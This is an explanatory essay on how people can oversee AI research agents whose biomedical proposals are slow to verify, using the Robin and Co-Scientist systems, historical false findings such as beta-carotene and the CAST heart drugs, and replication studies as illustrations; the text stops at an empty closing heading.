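# Overseeing AI Research Agents Whose Biomedical Findings Are Hard to Verify

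## What do AI research agents do in biomedicine, and why is their work hard to check?

An AI research agent is a system that pursues a research goal over many steps by searching, running code and using other tools. It is built on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and generates text in response to requests. In biomedicine, these agents read the published literature, analyse laboratory and patient data, and propose causes of disease, drug targets and treatments. Laboratories and hospitals test these proposals far more slowly than agents write them, so the people who fund, run or rely on the agents have to decide which proposals to pursue before anyone has tested them. This is hard because a proposal can be wrong even if it is fluent and well referenced.

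### One run of a research agent

In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent when the software, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. A chatbot does not qualify when a scientist types in one question after another, because the scientist is still choosing every step.

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes a run of an AI research system in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The system, also called Robin, is a set of cooperating agents from FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation. The goal its makers gave it was just the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin turned the name into general questions about how the disease works and passed each one to a literature-search agent. It then proposed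 ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, drawing on 151 papers. For each mechanism, it wrote a report on a test in cells that could show whether a drug interferes with that mechanism.

A language model then ranked the reports by comparing them two at a time and picking a winner from each pair. The top-ranked report proposed helping the cells that support the retina clear away debris. Robin then ran a second search based on that strategy, covering about 400 papers, and identified 30 existing drugs. It wrote an evaluation of each drug, including its limitations, and ranked the drugs the same way.

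People did the laboratory work. They tested the top five candidates, but used fluorescent beads instead of the photoreceptor fragments Robin had suggested feeding the cells, because beads were available. They uploaded the measurements with a short instruction saying what type of analysis they wanted, and an analysis agent wrote and ran the code. Its answers can differ between runs on the same data. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the language model, but the analysis also requires judgement, such as deciding which signals come from living cells and which from debris, and human analysts differ on this too. Robin can therefore run ten analyses in parallel and look for a consensus. Robin then summarised what the data suggested, recommended a follow-up experiment and proposed the next batch of drugs.

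Only the lab work in that sequence tested a hypothesis on living cells. A model ranked the 30 drugs by reading reports that other models had written, and that ranking decided which five were tested. Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, ranks hypotheses in a similar tournament and scores them with Elo ratings, the points system used in competitive chess. A chess player's rating rises after a win, while a hypothesis's rating rises when a model prefers it on paper. That preference is some evidence that the hypothesis is plausible, but it still needs verification, which means finding out whether it is true.

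### From a pattern in data to a patient's life

In a hypothetical example, an agent puts the claim "drug X slows liver scarring" at the top of such a ranking. Liver scarring, or fibrosis, builds up over years of damage and can end in cirrhosis, when scar tissue has replaced much of the organ. Evidence for the claim can come from five stages: a pattern in data, a test in cells, a test in animals, a trial in people, and finally what happens to patients.

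The agent might have found drug X in hospital records, where people who take it for high blood pressure have less scarring than people who do not. The search takes a few hours of computing. It shows that taking the drug is associated with less scarring, but not why. People who take drug X may drink less or see a doctor more often, and the drug itself may have no effect on scarring.

To test drug X in cells, researchers grow liver cells in a dish, add the drug and measure how much collagen, the main protein of scar tissue, the cells make. If treated cells reliably make less than untreated ones, the drug caused the reduction, at that dose and in that dish. But a flat layer of cells is a poor model of a liver. According to *Reconstructing Liver Fibrosis*, a review of laboratory models, it lacks the organ's three-dimensional structure, the contact between different kinds of cell, much of the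 immune system, the exchange between gut and liver, and the long course of the disease. Liver cells also quickly lose their characteristic features when grown flat.

Mice and rats let researchers study a whole liver in a living body. Researchers scar the liver by tying off the bile duct or giving a toxic chemical such as carbon tetrachloride, then treat some of the animals and compare them with the rest. But rodents differ from people in their bile acids, metabolism and immune cells, and in how well their livers regenerate. *Engineering in vitro models of liver fibrosis* lists these differences among the reasons drugs that work in rodents later fail in development. Many animal models also stop at early or intermediate scarring, as *Advances in Extracellular Matrix-Associated Diagnostics and Therapeutics* points out, while the decisive trials enrol patients with more advanced disease.

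Some laboratories try to close that gap. *Pegozafermin Shows Cirrhosis Regression in Mice* (Abilov, 2026) describes a study in a mouse model of metabolic dysfunction–associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. The researchers deliberately waited until the mice had advanced scarring or cirrhosis before giving them pegozafermin, and the drug brought liver collagen below its starting level. As of November 2026, no drug had been approved for people whose MASH has reached cirrhosis, so mouse results like this one have yet to lead to an approved treatment for them.

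In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get drug X and which get a placebo, so a large enough difference between the groups suggests that the drug caused it. What the trial shows depends on what doctors measure and for how long. *Saroglitazar Resolves MASH Without Fibrosis Worsening* (Brooks, 2026) reports that after 52 weeks, saroglitazar had cleared the inflammation of MASH without worsening the scarring in 39.1% of patients, against 13.7% on placebo. Several indirect markers of scarring also improved, but the trial missed its target for improvement in the scarring itself, which pathologists judge from liver tissue. Whether such a trial supports the claim "drug X slows liver scarring" depends on which measurement the reader uses. *Efruxifermin Shows Durable Antifibrotic Response in MASH Through 96 Weeks* (Brooks, 2026) covers two trials of another drug in which some patients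 first responded late, by week 96, so a shorter study would have counted them as failures.

Patients care about liver failure, transplants and death, but these can take many years to occur in numbers large enough to compare. Trials therefore often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. In an interview, *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality* (Joszt and Younossi, 2026), the liver specialist Zobair Younossi argues that the stage of scarring is the strongest independent predictor of death, and that having MASH does not further help predict death once doctors account for that stage. On that evidence, saroglitazar missed the more informative endpoint, reduced scarring, although it met the one for resolution of MASH. Even scarring may be a poor surrogate, because a drug that reduces it might do harm in another way and so not lengthen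 life, although patients with less scarring live longer. Finding out requires counting deaths and cases of liver failure among treated and untreated patients.

### Why proofs and programs are easier to check

A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step against the rules of logic, often in seconds. If the proof passes, the theorem follows, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Programmers can check software almost as well by running it on test cases and comparing the output with the right answer, although a pass covers only the cases in the test.

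Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by two criteria: whether passing guarantees that the claim is true, and how hard it is for an AI system to pass with a wrong claim. Proof checkers rank highest, followed by executable tests and then by physical experiments and simulators. Citations to sources rank lower, followed by the judgement of human experts and then by a model's own opinion of the work. Ding and colleagues argue for this order but don't measure it, and their survey deals mainly with computational research. Still, the ranking is a reason to give Robin's bench test much more weight than its tournament.

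Experiments fall short of proofs in several ways. First, their results need interpretation. If collagen falls in the dish, drug X may have switched off scarring or poisoned the cells that make collagen, and the collagen reading is the same in both cases. Ding and colleagues make the general point that an assay (a laboratory measurement) registers whether a result occurred but does not test an agent's explanation for it. Second, results are noisy. In the saroglitazar trial, about one in seven placebo patients cleared the inflammation without the drug, so one patient's recovery is weak evidence that the drug works, and researchers need to compare groups. Third, experiments take time, from weeks for cells to years for patients. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarizes these limits in its statement that physical verification is "slow, partial,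 and itself requires interpretation".

How easily results can be checked affects what sort of AI research can succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that when checking takes almost no resources, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that pass, and that this method has improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Wrong candidates there waste only computing time, whereas in biomedicine each one uses up cells, animals or patients' time. Biomedical feedback is also sparse, late and noisy, so it is hard for an agent or the people overseeing it to learn which kinds of guess tend to be right.

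### Cheap ideas and slow tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, builds a wider argument on this contrast. The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a process in which people propose ideas (conjectures) and tests weed out the false ones (refutations). The essay argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly easy to produce, while refutations still need laboratories, institutions and time. Automated laboratories help only in part, because they suit only some fields, are expensive and at an early stage, and cannot make a cell line grow faster. The Stanford data scientist James Zou made a similar point to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, saying that automation so far covers mostly some chemistry experiments and that work with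 animals is much harder to automate.

Google DeepMind makes research agents and, in the essay, asks governments to pay for more testing capacity, so it has a stake in the diagnosis. Cory-Wright, at Imperial College London, reaches the same conclusion in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, but gives no data. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, includes a survey of 637 scientists. According to Hall, 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 44% had seen their main bottleneck move to later stages such as experiments and data collection. These figures are based on scientists' own impressions, cover many fields besides biomedicine, and may over-represent heavy users of AI because participants were recruited through online panels. The survey is consistent with the essay's account but doesn't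 show how large the effect is in drug research.

Whether a backlog does harm depends on how well agents choose among hypotheses. Most scientists already had more ideas than they could test, as Google DeepMind concedes, and they lacked help choosing among them. If agents choose well, each experiment is likelier to succeed and the same laboratories produce more. Bad choices fill the backlog with false leads, which are findings that look well supported and attract further work but are not true. It is impossible to tell which is happening from the number of hypotheses waiting to be tested.

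### Three questions about one report

In the survey, 46% of scientists who save time by using AI said they spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The average saving was just under seven hours a week, and a quarter of that is about an hour and three-quarters. In that time, a scientist could open the references in an agent's report on drug X and perhaps rerun its code, but could not come close to finding out whether drug X works. Someone who says a report "checks out" could mean that it is faithful to its sources and data, that its hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis matters for patients, so it helps to ask which.

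A checker can assess a report's faithfulness without lab work, by confirming that the cited papers exist, that they support the sentences citing them, and that the code produces the numbers in the text. This takes care and often expertise, because language models still make things up, and one invented claim deep in a long report can invalidate the whole argument.

Whether a report is faithful to its sources does not determine whether its conclusions are true. An agent can describe every published study of drug X correctly and still reach a false conclusion, for instance because researchers never wrote up the studies in which the drug didn't seem to work. Ding and colleagues observe that checking sources covers only where a claim came from, not whether the evidence implies the conclusion, which is where clinical claims fail. Conversely, a sloppy report with a made-up reference may contain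 a hypothesis that happens to be right. Finding out whether a conclusion is true requires a new test or data that the agent has not already used.

Even if Drug X slows scarring, that doesn't guarantee that it will benefit a given patient. The effect might be too small to prevent liver failure or limited to early disease, or the side effects might outweigh the gain. A positive test in cells doesn't rule out any of these problems. Readers may mistake an answer to the easiest question for evidence on the harder ones, and believe that the drug works because they found forty correct references.

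Oversight of a research agent means that people monitor its work, judge whether its output is good enough to act on, and can correct or stop it. This oversight is only as good as their ability to tell good output from bad. Ding and colleagues find that developers often present a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person verifies, what information they see, or how anyone tracks their accuracy.

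Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks too hard or too numerous for them to judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may know less about the subject than either system.

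## Which convincing biomedical findings turned out to be false, and what exposed them?

Debate works as oversight only if the judge can recognise the better-supported case. Biomedical experts make such judgements for a living, yet they have sometimes trusted a finding for a decade or more before someone exposed a serious error in it. Four well-documented examples concern a dietary supplement, a class of heart drugs, a set of genes and a protein in the brain. The evidence was weak in a different way each time, so different checks exposed the errors.

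### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

Beta-carotene, the pigment that makes carrots orange, looked in the 1980s like a cheap way to prevent lung cancer. It is an antioxidant, which means it can neutralise reactive oxygen molecules that damage DNA and can make cells cancerous. People who ate more of it also got less lung cancer. The review *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids* describes a 19-year study, published in 1981, in which lung cancer was most common in the quarter of participants who ate the least carotene. Nine major case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, all linked a higher intake of carotenoids (the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene) to a lower risk. In seven more studies, researchers measured beta-carotene in blood and still found the link after adjusting for smoking.

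Researchers in Finland then ran the ATBC trial, named after the two supplements it tested, alpha-tocopherol (a form of vitamin E) and beta-carotene. They randomly assigned 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 to take beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or a placebo every day for five to eight years. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports that the men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer than the men who did not, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) of 3% to 36%. Their death rate from all causes was 8% higher. There were 876 lung cancers in the whole trial, so an 18% difference comes to about 70 extra cases among the roughly 14,500 men who took beta-carotene.

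The increase might have been a fluke, since it could be as small as 3%, but a second trial was already under way. The Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) tested beta-carotene together with vitamin A in 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers. The investigators stopped it in January 1996, 21 months early. According to *Lycopene, Carotenoids, and Retinoids in Cancer Chemoprevention*, the treated group had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths. The danger seems to be specific to people whose lungs are already under strain. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A* discusses the Physicians' Health Study, in which 22,071 male doctors took beta-carotene or a placebo for almost 13 years. The supplement had no clear effect on lung cancer. Only 11% of the doctors smoked, and only 178 developed the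 disease.

The earlier studies most likely misled people through confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Smokers tend to eat fewer fruits and vegetables, as *Phytochemicals in Cancer Treatment and Cancer Prevention* notes, so people with little beta-carotene in their blood are more likely to be heavy smokers. Researchers can adjust for smoking only as well as they can measure it, and two people who report smoking a pack a day may inhale very different amounts of smoke.

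The ATBC result came 13 years after the 1981 study, and more observational studies would not have shortened the wait. They would probably have agreed with the first nine, since the association is still there. The July 2026 review of lycopene, carotenoids and retinoids lists several cohort studies in which people with more beta-carotene in their diet or blood had less lung cancer. Researchers found the error only when they randomly assigned who took the supplement.

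### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1970s, doctors learned that the anaesthetic lidocaine could suppress such irregular heart rhythms (arrhythmias). John Hampton of the University of Nottingham recalled in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library that it then "seemed obvious" that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent early deaths. Drug companies developed new drugs on the same reasoning, including flecainide and encainide, which reached the US market in 1986 and 1987. The evidence for these two drugs was a reduction in extra beats on heart recordings, which was a surrogate endpoint, and nobody had shown that patients lived longer.

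The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths from arrhythmia. Doctors first gave each patient one of three drugs and used a portable recorder to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, which was the surrogate outcome. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those patients entered the randomised comparison with a placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, against 22 of 725 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. Nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

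The investigators stopped testing both drugs and continued with the third, moricizine. As *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains, they also changed the rules to recruit patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who had more to gain. They stopped that trial early too, because of excess deaths. According to Hampton, the drugs probably caused arrhythmias themselves.

Hampton had seen a warning nine years before CAST. In 1980, he and his colleagues gave 95 people who had just had a heart attack either a placebo or lorcainide, a related drug. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, a difference that large would occur in fewer than two such trials in a hundred. The researchers still attributed it to chance. They had designed the trial to measure arrhythmias,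 they saw no pattern in the causes of death, and under the accepted rules an unplanned finding was a hypothesis for later study. Several journals rejected the paper, the researchers lost interest, and the result stayed unpublished until 1993.

There were other published warnings. Hampton cites a 1988 review that pooled 14 trials and estimated that antiarrhythmic drugs raised the odds of early death by about a third, although the data were also just compatible with no effect. A 1989 review of eight hospital trials found a statistically significant increase in deaths.

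Some experts had doubts from the start. Jon Leefmann, a philosopher of science, recounts the history in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021), drawing on work by Bennett Holman. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra heartbeats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed drugs to suppress them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies then held a conference on whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats instead. On Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support, most of the speakers favoured counting beats, and the FDA accepted this measure although several of its staff knew that reducing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit. The companies had thus helped to create the expert consensus that doctors later heard about.

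The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is uncertain. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* put it at more than 50,000 in two years. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) tested that claim in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*. They reasoned that if the drugs had killed 6,000 to 25,000 people a year, national death rates from coronary disease should have risen above their trend when sales peaked in 1987 and 1988. Instead, rates fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991, even as sales of this type of drug rose and then dropped by 75% after CAST. This is good evidence against the highest estimates, but national figures are too coarse to reveal a few thousand extra deaths a year, and improvements in heart care could have hidden a larger number.

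### Genes for depression

Depression runs partly in families, and in the 1990s researchers began looking for the genes responsible. Reading a person's whole genome was too expensive, so they picked "candidate genes" that seemed likely to matter given what they knew of the brain. The favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block. The gene comes in a short and a long version. Early studies linked it to depression, but attempts to replicate the finding with new data gave mixed results.

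In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed an explanation for the mixed results. They reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version of the gene, so a study that ignored stress could easily miss the gene's effect. Other scientists had cited their paper more than 8,000 times by July 2018, and many looked for similar interactions between genes and environment.

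Most of these studies were far too small. Among 103 published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people, yet 65% reported positive results. Later genome-wide scans showed that any one variant has little influence. The variant with the strongest signal in a scan of about 480,000 people raised the odds of depression by 4.4%, and a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 345 people, a positive result was much more likely to be noise. Selective publication hid the problem. Of the papers that announced a new interaction, 96% had a significant result, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

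Richard Border and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested this idea in a much larger study, described in Medical Xpress's *Study debunks 'depression genes' hypotheses* (2019). They examined the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied most, using data from 621,214 people. The team preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods before the main analysis so they could not adjust the plan to suit the results. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants was linked to depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes did.

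Defenders of the candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely, often with a short questionnaire. Border's team simulated that problem and found that their study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to detect, even if half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma had been assigned by chance. The same questionnaires also detected undisputed causes of depression. People who reported childhood trauma had 66% higher odds of depression, while the supposed interaction between childhood trauma and the serotonin transporter gene was close to zero. One gene, DRD2, showed a link to depression in only one of the two main datasets.

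The team's results also show how analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among defensible ways of analysing the same data, could have produced so many positive papers. A researcher can measure depression by counting episodes or scoring current symptoms, and can define adversity as abuse, recent trauma or poverty. Border's team tried 32 such combinations for each variant. For the serotonin transporter gene, the lowest p-value among the 32 was 0.041, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur about 4% of the time if there were no interaction. Many journals treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Nine of the 16 variants had at least one combination below 0.05, though none passed the stricter threshold that the team had set in advance to allow for testing many variants. A researcher who ran or reported only one of those combinations would have had a publishable finding.

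This test came sixteen years after the 2003 paper. The clearest loss was scientific effort, since researchers had done thousands of studies on the candidate genes and closely related ideas over a quarter of a century.

### Aβ∗56 and Alzheimer's disease

Clumps of a protein called amyloid-beta build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. By 2006, researchers had tried for years to help patients by clearing amyloid, but the experimental drugs had failed. Sylvain Lesné and Karen Ashe of the University of Minnesota and their colleagues then proposed that a specific form of amyloid-beta impairs memory (*A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory*, *Nature*, 2006).

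The researchers studied mice that carried a human gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. The mice had normal memories until about six months of age, then began to forget, although their brain cells were not yet dying. The team reported that a small cluster of amyloid-beta, which they named Aβ∗56, built up as the mice lost their memory, and that rats injected with it developed memory problems. The injections strengthened the case because they appeared to show that the protein caused the memory problems, which timing alone could not show.

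In July 2022, an investigation by the journal *Science* presented evidence that someone had manipulated images in this paper and in many others Lesné co-authored. *Nature* retracted the paper on 24 June 2024, 18 years after publishing it. Its editors wrote in the *Retraction Note* (2024) that the figures showed signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and that the original records could not confirm the data. Ashe and five other authors agreed to the retraction, but Lesné disagreed. Another journal retracted a paper by Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, also from the Minnesota group, over concerns that one of its images duplicated one in the *Nature* paper.

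Scientists dispute how far the paper misdirected the field. A *Science* news report, *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images*, says that many researchers embraced Aβ∗56 as a target and that funding for related work rose sharply. Ashe replied on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, that the amyloid drugs in use target a different type of cluster from the one that includes Aβ∗56. If so, her paper cannot be blamed for the failures of those drugs. Ashe has an obvious interest in this argument, but companies were testing drugs against amyloid well before 2006, which supports part of it. The paper probably drew money and attention to one branch of amyloid research without creating the wider theory.

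Whether Aβ∗56 impairs memory is also still unresolved, because the retraction removed evidence for the claim but didn't show that it is false. According to Medical Xpress (2024), Ashe agreed to the retraction reluctantly because she had published follow-up work that in her view confirmed the finding. She also reports that her laboratory regularly detects the protein in some of its mice. Since the doubts concern work from that laboratory, replication by an independent group would be much stronger evidence.

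### Why a good mechanism was no guarantee

All four claims came with a coherent biological explanation. Antioxidants can protect DNA, some extra heartbeats turn into fatal rhythms, antidepressants act on serotonin, and amyloid builds up in Alzheimer's disease. In the first three cases, researchers wrongly assumed that a real process was strong enough, and free enough of side effects, to produce the predicted result in people. With Aβ∗56, a believable mechanism made it easier to accept data that nobody could later verify.

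Explanations are also easy to produce once a result is known. The review *From laboratory to clinic* attributes the harm from beta-carotene to oxygen levels in smokers' lungs, where the pigment promotes oxidation instead of preventing it. The review of phytochemicals attributes the harm to doses far above those in a normal diet, but *From laboratory to clinic* reports that the harm does not seem to depend on dose. Either explanation may be right, but if ATBC had found less cancer, the original antioxidant explanation would have fitted just as well. A good explanation does little to help predict a trial's result when biologists can readily explain either outcome.

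Mechanisms still help researchers decide what to test, and many true findings have them too. Holman argues that the heart-drug case gives no general reason to trust statistics over mechanisms, because company influence explains much of why doctors relied on the mechanism. The four cases show that a false claim can have as good a mechanism as a true one, but they can't show how often well-explained claims fail, because they were chosen for having gone wrong. Measuring that rate requires counts across whole fields.

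### What a careful reader could have noticed

None of the beta-carotene studies assigned people to take the pigment. Most of the blood studies also found a stronger link with eating fruit and vegetables than with carotenoids, which suggests that something else in the diet, or in the lives of people who eat well, was responsible. A careful reader had enough reason to call the claim unproven, but would have found nothing in the studies to suggest that the supplement would cause cancer.

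Readers could see the flaw in the heart-drug papers, which reported extra beats and not deaths. Even so, the size of the harm surprised specialists. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found it especially surprising because the patients in CAST had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia. The lorcainide result would have helped, but an AI agent that searched the whole literature in 1988 would have missed it because the trial's authors had not managed to publish it.

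The depression gene studies gave readers the best chance of spotting a false finding, because every paper states its sample size. By the early 2000s, critics were arguing that the first findings were artefacts. But they couldn't yet show how small the real effects were, because that took genome-wide studies of hundreds of thousands of people. Readers also couldn't tell how many analyses the authors had tried before the one they reported. Border and colleagues themselves call the candidate genes reasonable choices given what scientists knew in the 1990s.

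The reasoning in the Aβ∗56 paper was sound if the data were real, so checking the argument carefully would not have helped. The published images contained signs of manipulation that someone examining them closely could have found in 2006. Reviewers and readers evidently missed these signs or did not act on them. To confirm the problem, investigators also needed the laboratory's original records, which readers of the paper don't have.

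A good reader could have found reasons for caution in three of these cases, and a specialist could have found reasons for suspicion in the fourth, but neither could have established the truth by reading alone. An AI agent asked in 1990 whether beta-carotene prevents lung cancer could have accurately reported, with full references, that the evidence strongly suggested it does.

### A true finding that doctors doubted

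Rejecting persuasive findings until the proof is complete would be a mistake, because doubt can also cause harm. People may apply it more widely than the evidence supports. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 article, argues that doctors have extended the CAST result to heart conditions that the trial never studied. If that is right, some patients are going without a drug that could help them.

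The best-known case of excessive doubt concerns stomach ulcers. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed them on stomach acid. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, quotes the rule they learned: "no acid — no ulcer". Acid-reducing drugs such as cimetidine relieved the symptoms. But ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, according to a Lasker Foundation history.

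In 1979, the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed corkscrew-shaped bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in samples of stomach tissue. He and the physician Barry Marshall argued in *The Lancet* in 1983 that the bacteria caused ulcers. Kao (2000) writes that the medical community widely ridiculed the idea. According to the Lasker Foundation, medical experts had declared the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Popular accounts, including Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, wrongly say that he developed an ulcer.

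A panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antimicrobial drugs for ulcer patients with the infection until February 1994, according to The Biomedical Scientist. Many doctors took even longer to change what they prescribed, which is the subject of *Delayed Gratification* (Tanenbaum, 2005). Ulcers affected about a tenth of adults at the time, according to Discover, and Marshall watched patients lose their stomachs or bleed to death from a disease he believed he could treat. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

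Sceptics in 1983 had reason to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Warren and Marshall had found bacteria in people with ulcers, but this was an association, like the one between beta-carotene and lung cancer. The bacteria might have settled in tissue that acid had already damaged. Marshall's experiment on himself made that less likely, but it involved one person and did not produce an ulcer. The true claim about bacteria looked weaker than the false one about beta-carotene, which had many more studies behind it and fitted what experts already believed.

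The two claims differed in how quickly researchers could test them. The ATBC researchers had to follow thousands of men for years to see who developed cancer. To test the bacterial theory, doctors could give antibiotics to people who already had ulcers and see whether the ulcers returned, as they often did after treatment with acid-reducing drugs. Because this test was quick, doctors had good reason to ask for more evidence in 1983, but much less excuse for taking 11 years to agree on a treatment.

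## How often do biomedical findings fail, and what does it cost to find out?

Researchers can measure how often biomedical findings fail by repeating a batch of published experiments. Two drug companies, a US-based project and a network of laboratories in Brazil have each done this. Between about a tenth and a half of the findings held up, depending on the sample and the definition of success.

### Repeating published experiments

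The biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm published findings before spending money on drugs that depended on them. Over about ten years, its cancer scientists checked 53 papers they considered landmarks and confirmed the findings of six, or 11%. Begley and Ellis described the effort in *Nature* in 2012. When the team could not confirm a finding, it tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under their direction, occasionally in the authors' laboratory.

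Amgen's test was hard to pass because the company deliberately chose papers that reported something completely new. It also tried the findings in additional models, since a drug that works in only one strain of mouse is of little use to patients. In the six papers that held up, the researchers had taken care over controls and materials and had described all their data. In the other papers, the people analysing the results often knew which samples had received the treatment, and many papers reported a single experiment. Some of the failed papers had already led to trials in patients and to hundreds of further publications that built on the finding without testing it.

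Scientists at Bayer reported similar results in 2011 from a survey of the company's laboratory heads about 67 early projects, most of them in cancer. Bayer's own data fully agreed with the published data in only 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, the disagreements delayed the project or ended it. Findings from prestigious journals and findings reported by several independent groups did no better than others, though 67 projects are too few to rule out a modest difference. Neither company disclosed enough about the failed studies for outsiders to work out what had gone wrong.

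The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran publicly from 2013 to 2020. Its team chose 193 experiments from 53 high-impact cancer papers and hired independent laboratories to repeat them. Reviewers at the journal *eLife* had to approve each protocol and analysis plan before laboratory work began.

Scientists have no agreed definition of a successful replication, so *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) combined five criteria. For a positive finding, the first two were whether the new experiment gave a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and whether the old and new data together did so. The other three compared the sizes of the two effects, allowing for chance in different ways. Of 97 positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, 39 (40%) met at least three criteria, including 13 that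 met all five, while 21 met none. Null results, where the original experiment had found no effect, replicated more often (12 of 15).

The median effect was also 85% smaller in the new experiments than in the original ones. But 79% of the positive effects were in the same direction both times, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so some of the original effects were probably real but exaggerated. A research agent that takes effect sizes from such papers at face value will greatly overestimate how well a drug works.

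*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that a team planned to repeat 193 experiments and finished 50, from 23 papers, at about $53,000 per experiment. None of the 193 was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors for details. The team could obtain no data for 68% of the experiments, and for 32% the original authors did not reply or were no help. Once laboratory work began, two-thirds of the approved protocols needed changes. Each paper took an average of 197 weeks, or almost four years, including about 90 weeks in the laboratory.

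The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative was much cheaper. Its coordinators explain the design in an eLife interview, *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?* From a random sample of Brazilian life-science papers, they chose 60 experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of cell viability, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Three laboratories were to repeat each experiment from its published description, without knowing the original result. A committee that also could not see the results then judged whether each laboratory had carried out the method properly, and rejected almost a third of the attempts. That left 97 valid replications of 47 experiments.

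In the first version of the results, which the team posted in April 2025, success rates ranged from 15% to 45%. The rate was 15% when success meant that at least half of an experiment's replications were statistically significant, and 45% when it meant only that the original effect fell within the range the replications predicted. After the laboratories saw the original results, they counted 40% of the experiments as successes. The budget was about $208,000, or roughly $2,100 per valid replication. This figure is probably low because the methods were routine and the university laboratories already had the staff and equipment.

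### What a failed replication leaves open

These rates are not estimates of how many findings are true. A replication can fail because the original result was a fluke, or because the new experiment was too small or contained a mistake. The two results can also both be correct, if the effect depends on a detail that nobody thought important, such as the supplier of a chemical. For these reasons, Errington and colleagues wrote that their project had given them "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings".

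Authors whose work fails to replicate often reply that the second laboratory lacked the skill. Researchers in psychology tested that reply by repeating disputed replications with protocols that experts and the original authors had helped to revise, and the results did not improve. Skill may matter more in laboratory biology, because the Brazilian laboratories often got different results from one another even though they had no stake in the outcome. The coordinators suspect that some of the failures occurred because the methods are technically difficult. If so, some of the original findings are true but hard to reproduce, which is still a problem for a company that needs a drug to work in thousands of people.

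Replication projects also concentrate on false positives. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research, the work done before any human trial, to a diagnostic machine that picks out the ideas worth testing in patients. Like a medical test, it can also produce false negatives, and they point out that nobody knows how often preclinical research leads scientists to drop treatments that would have worked. A laboratory that demanded perfect replication of every finding would pursue fewer false leads but miss more treatments that work.

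### How many positive results are true?

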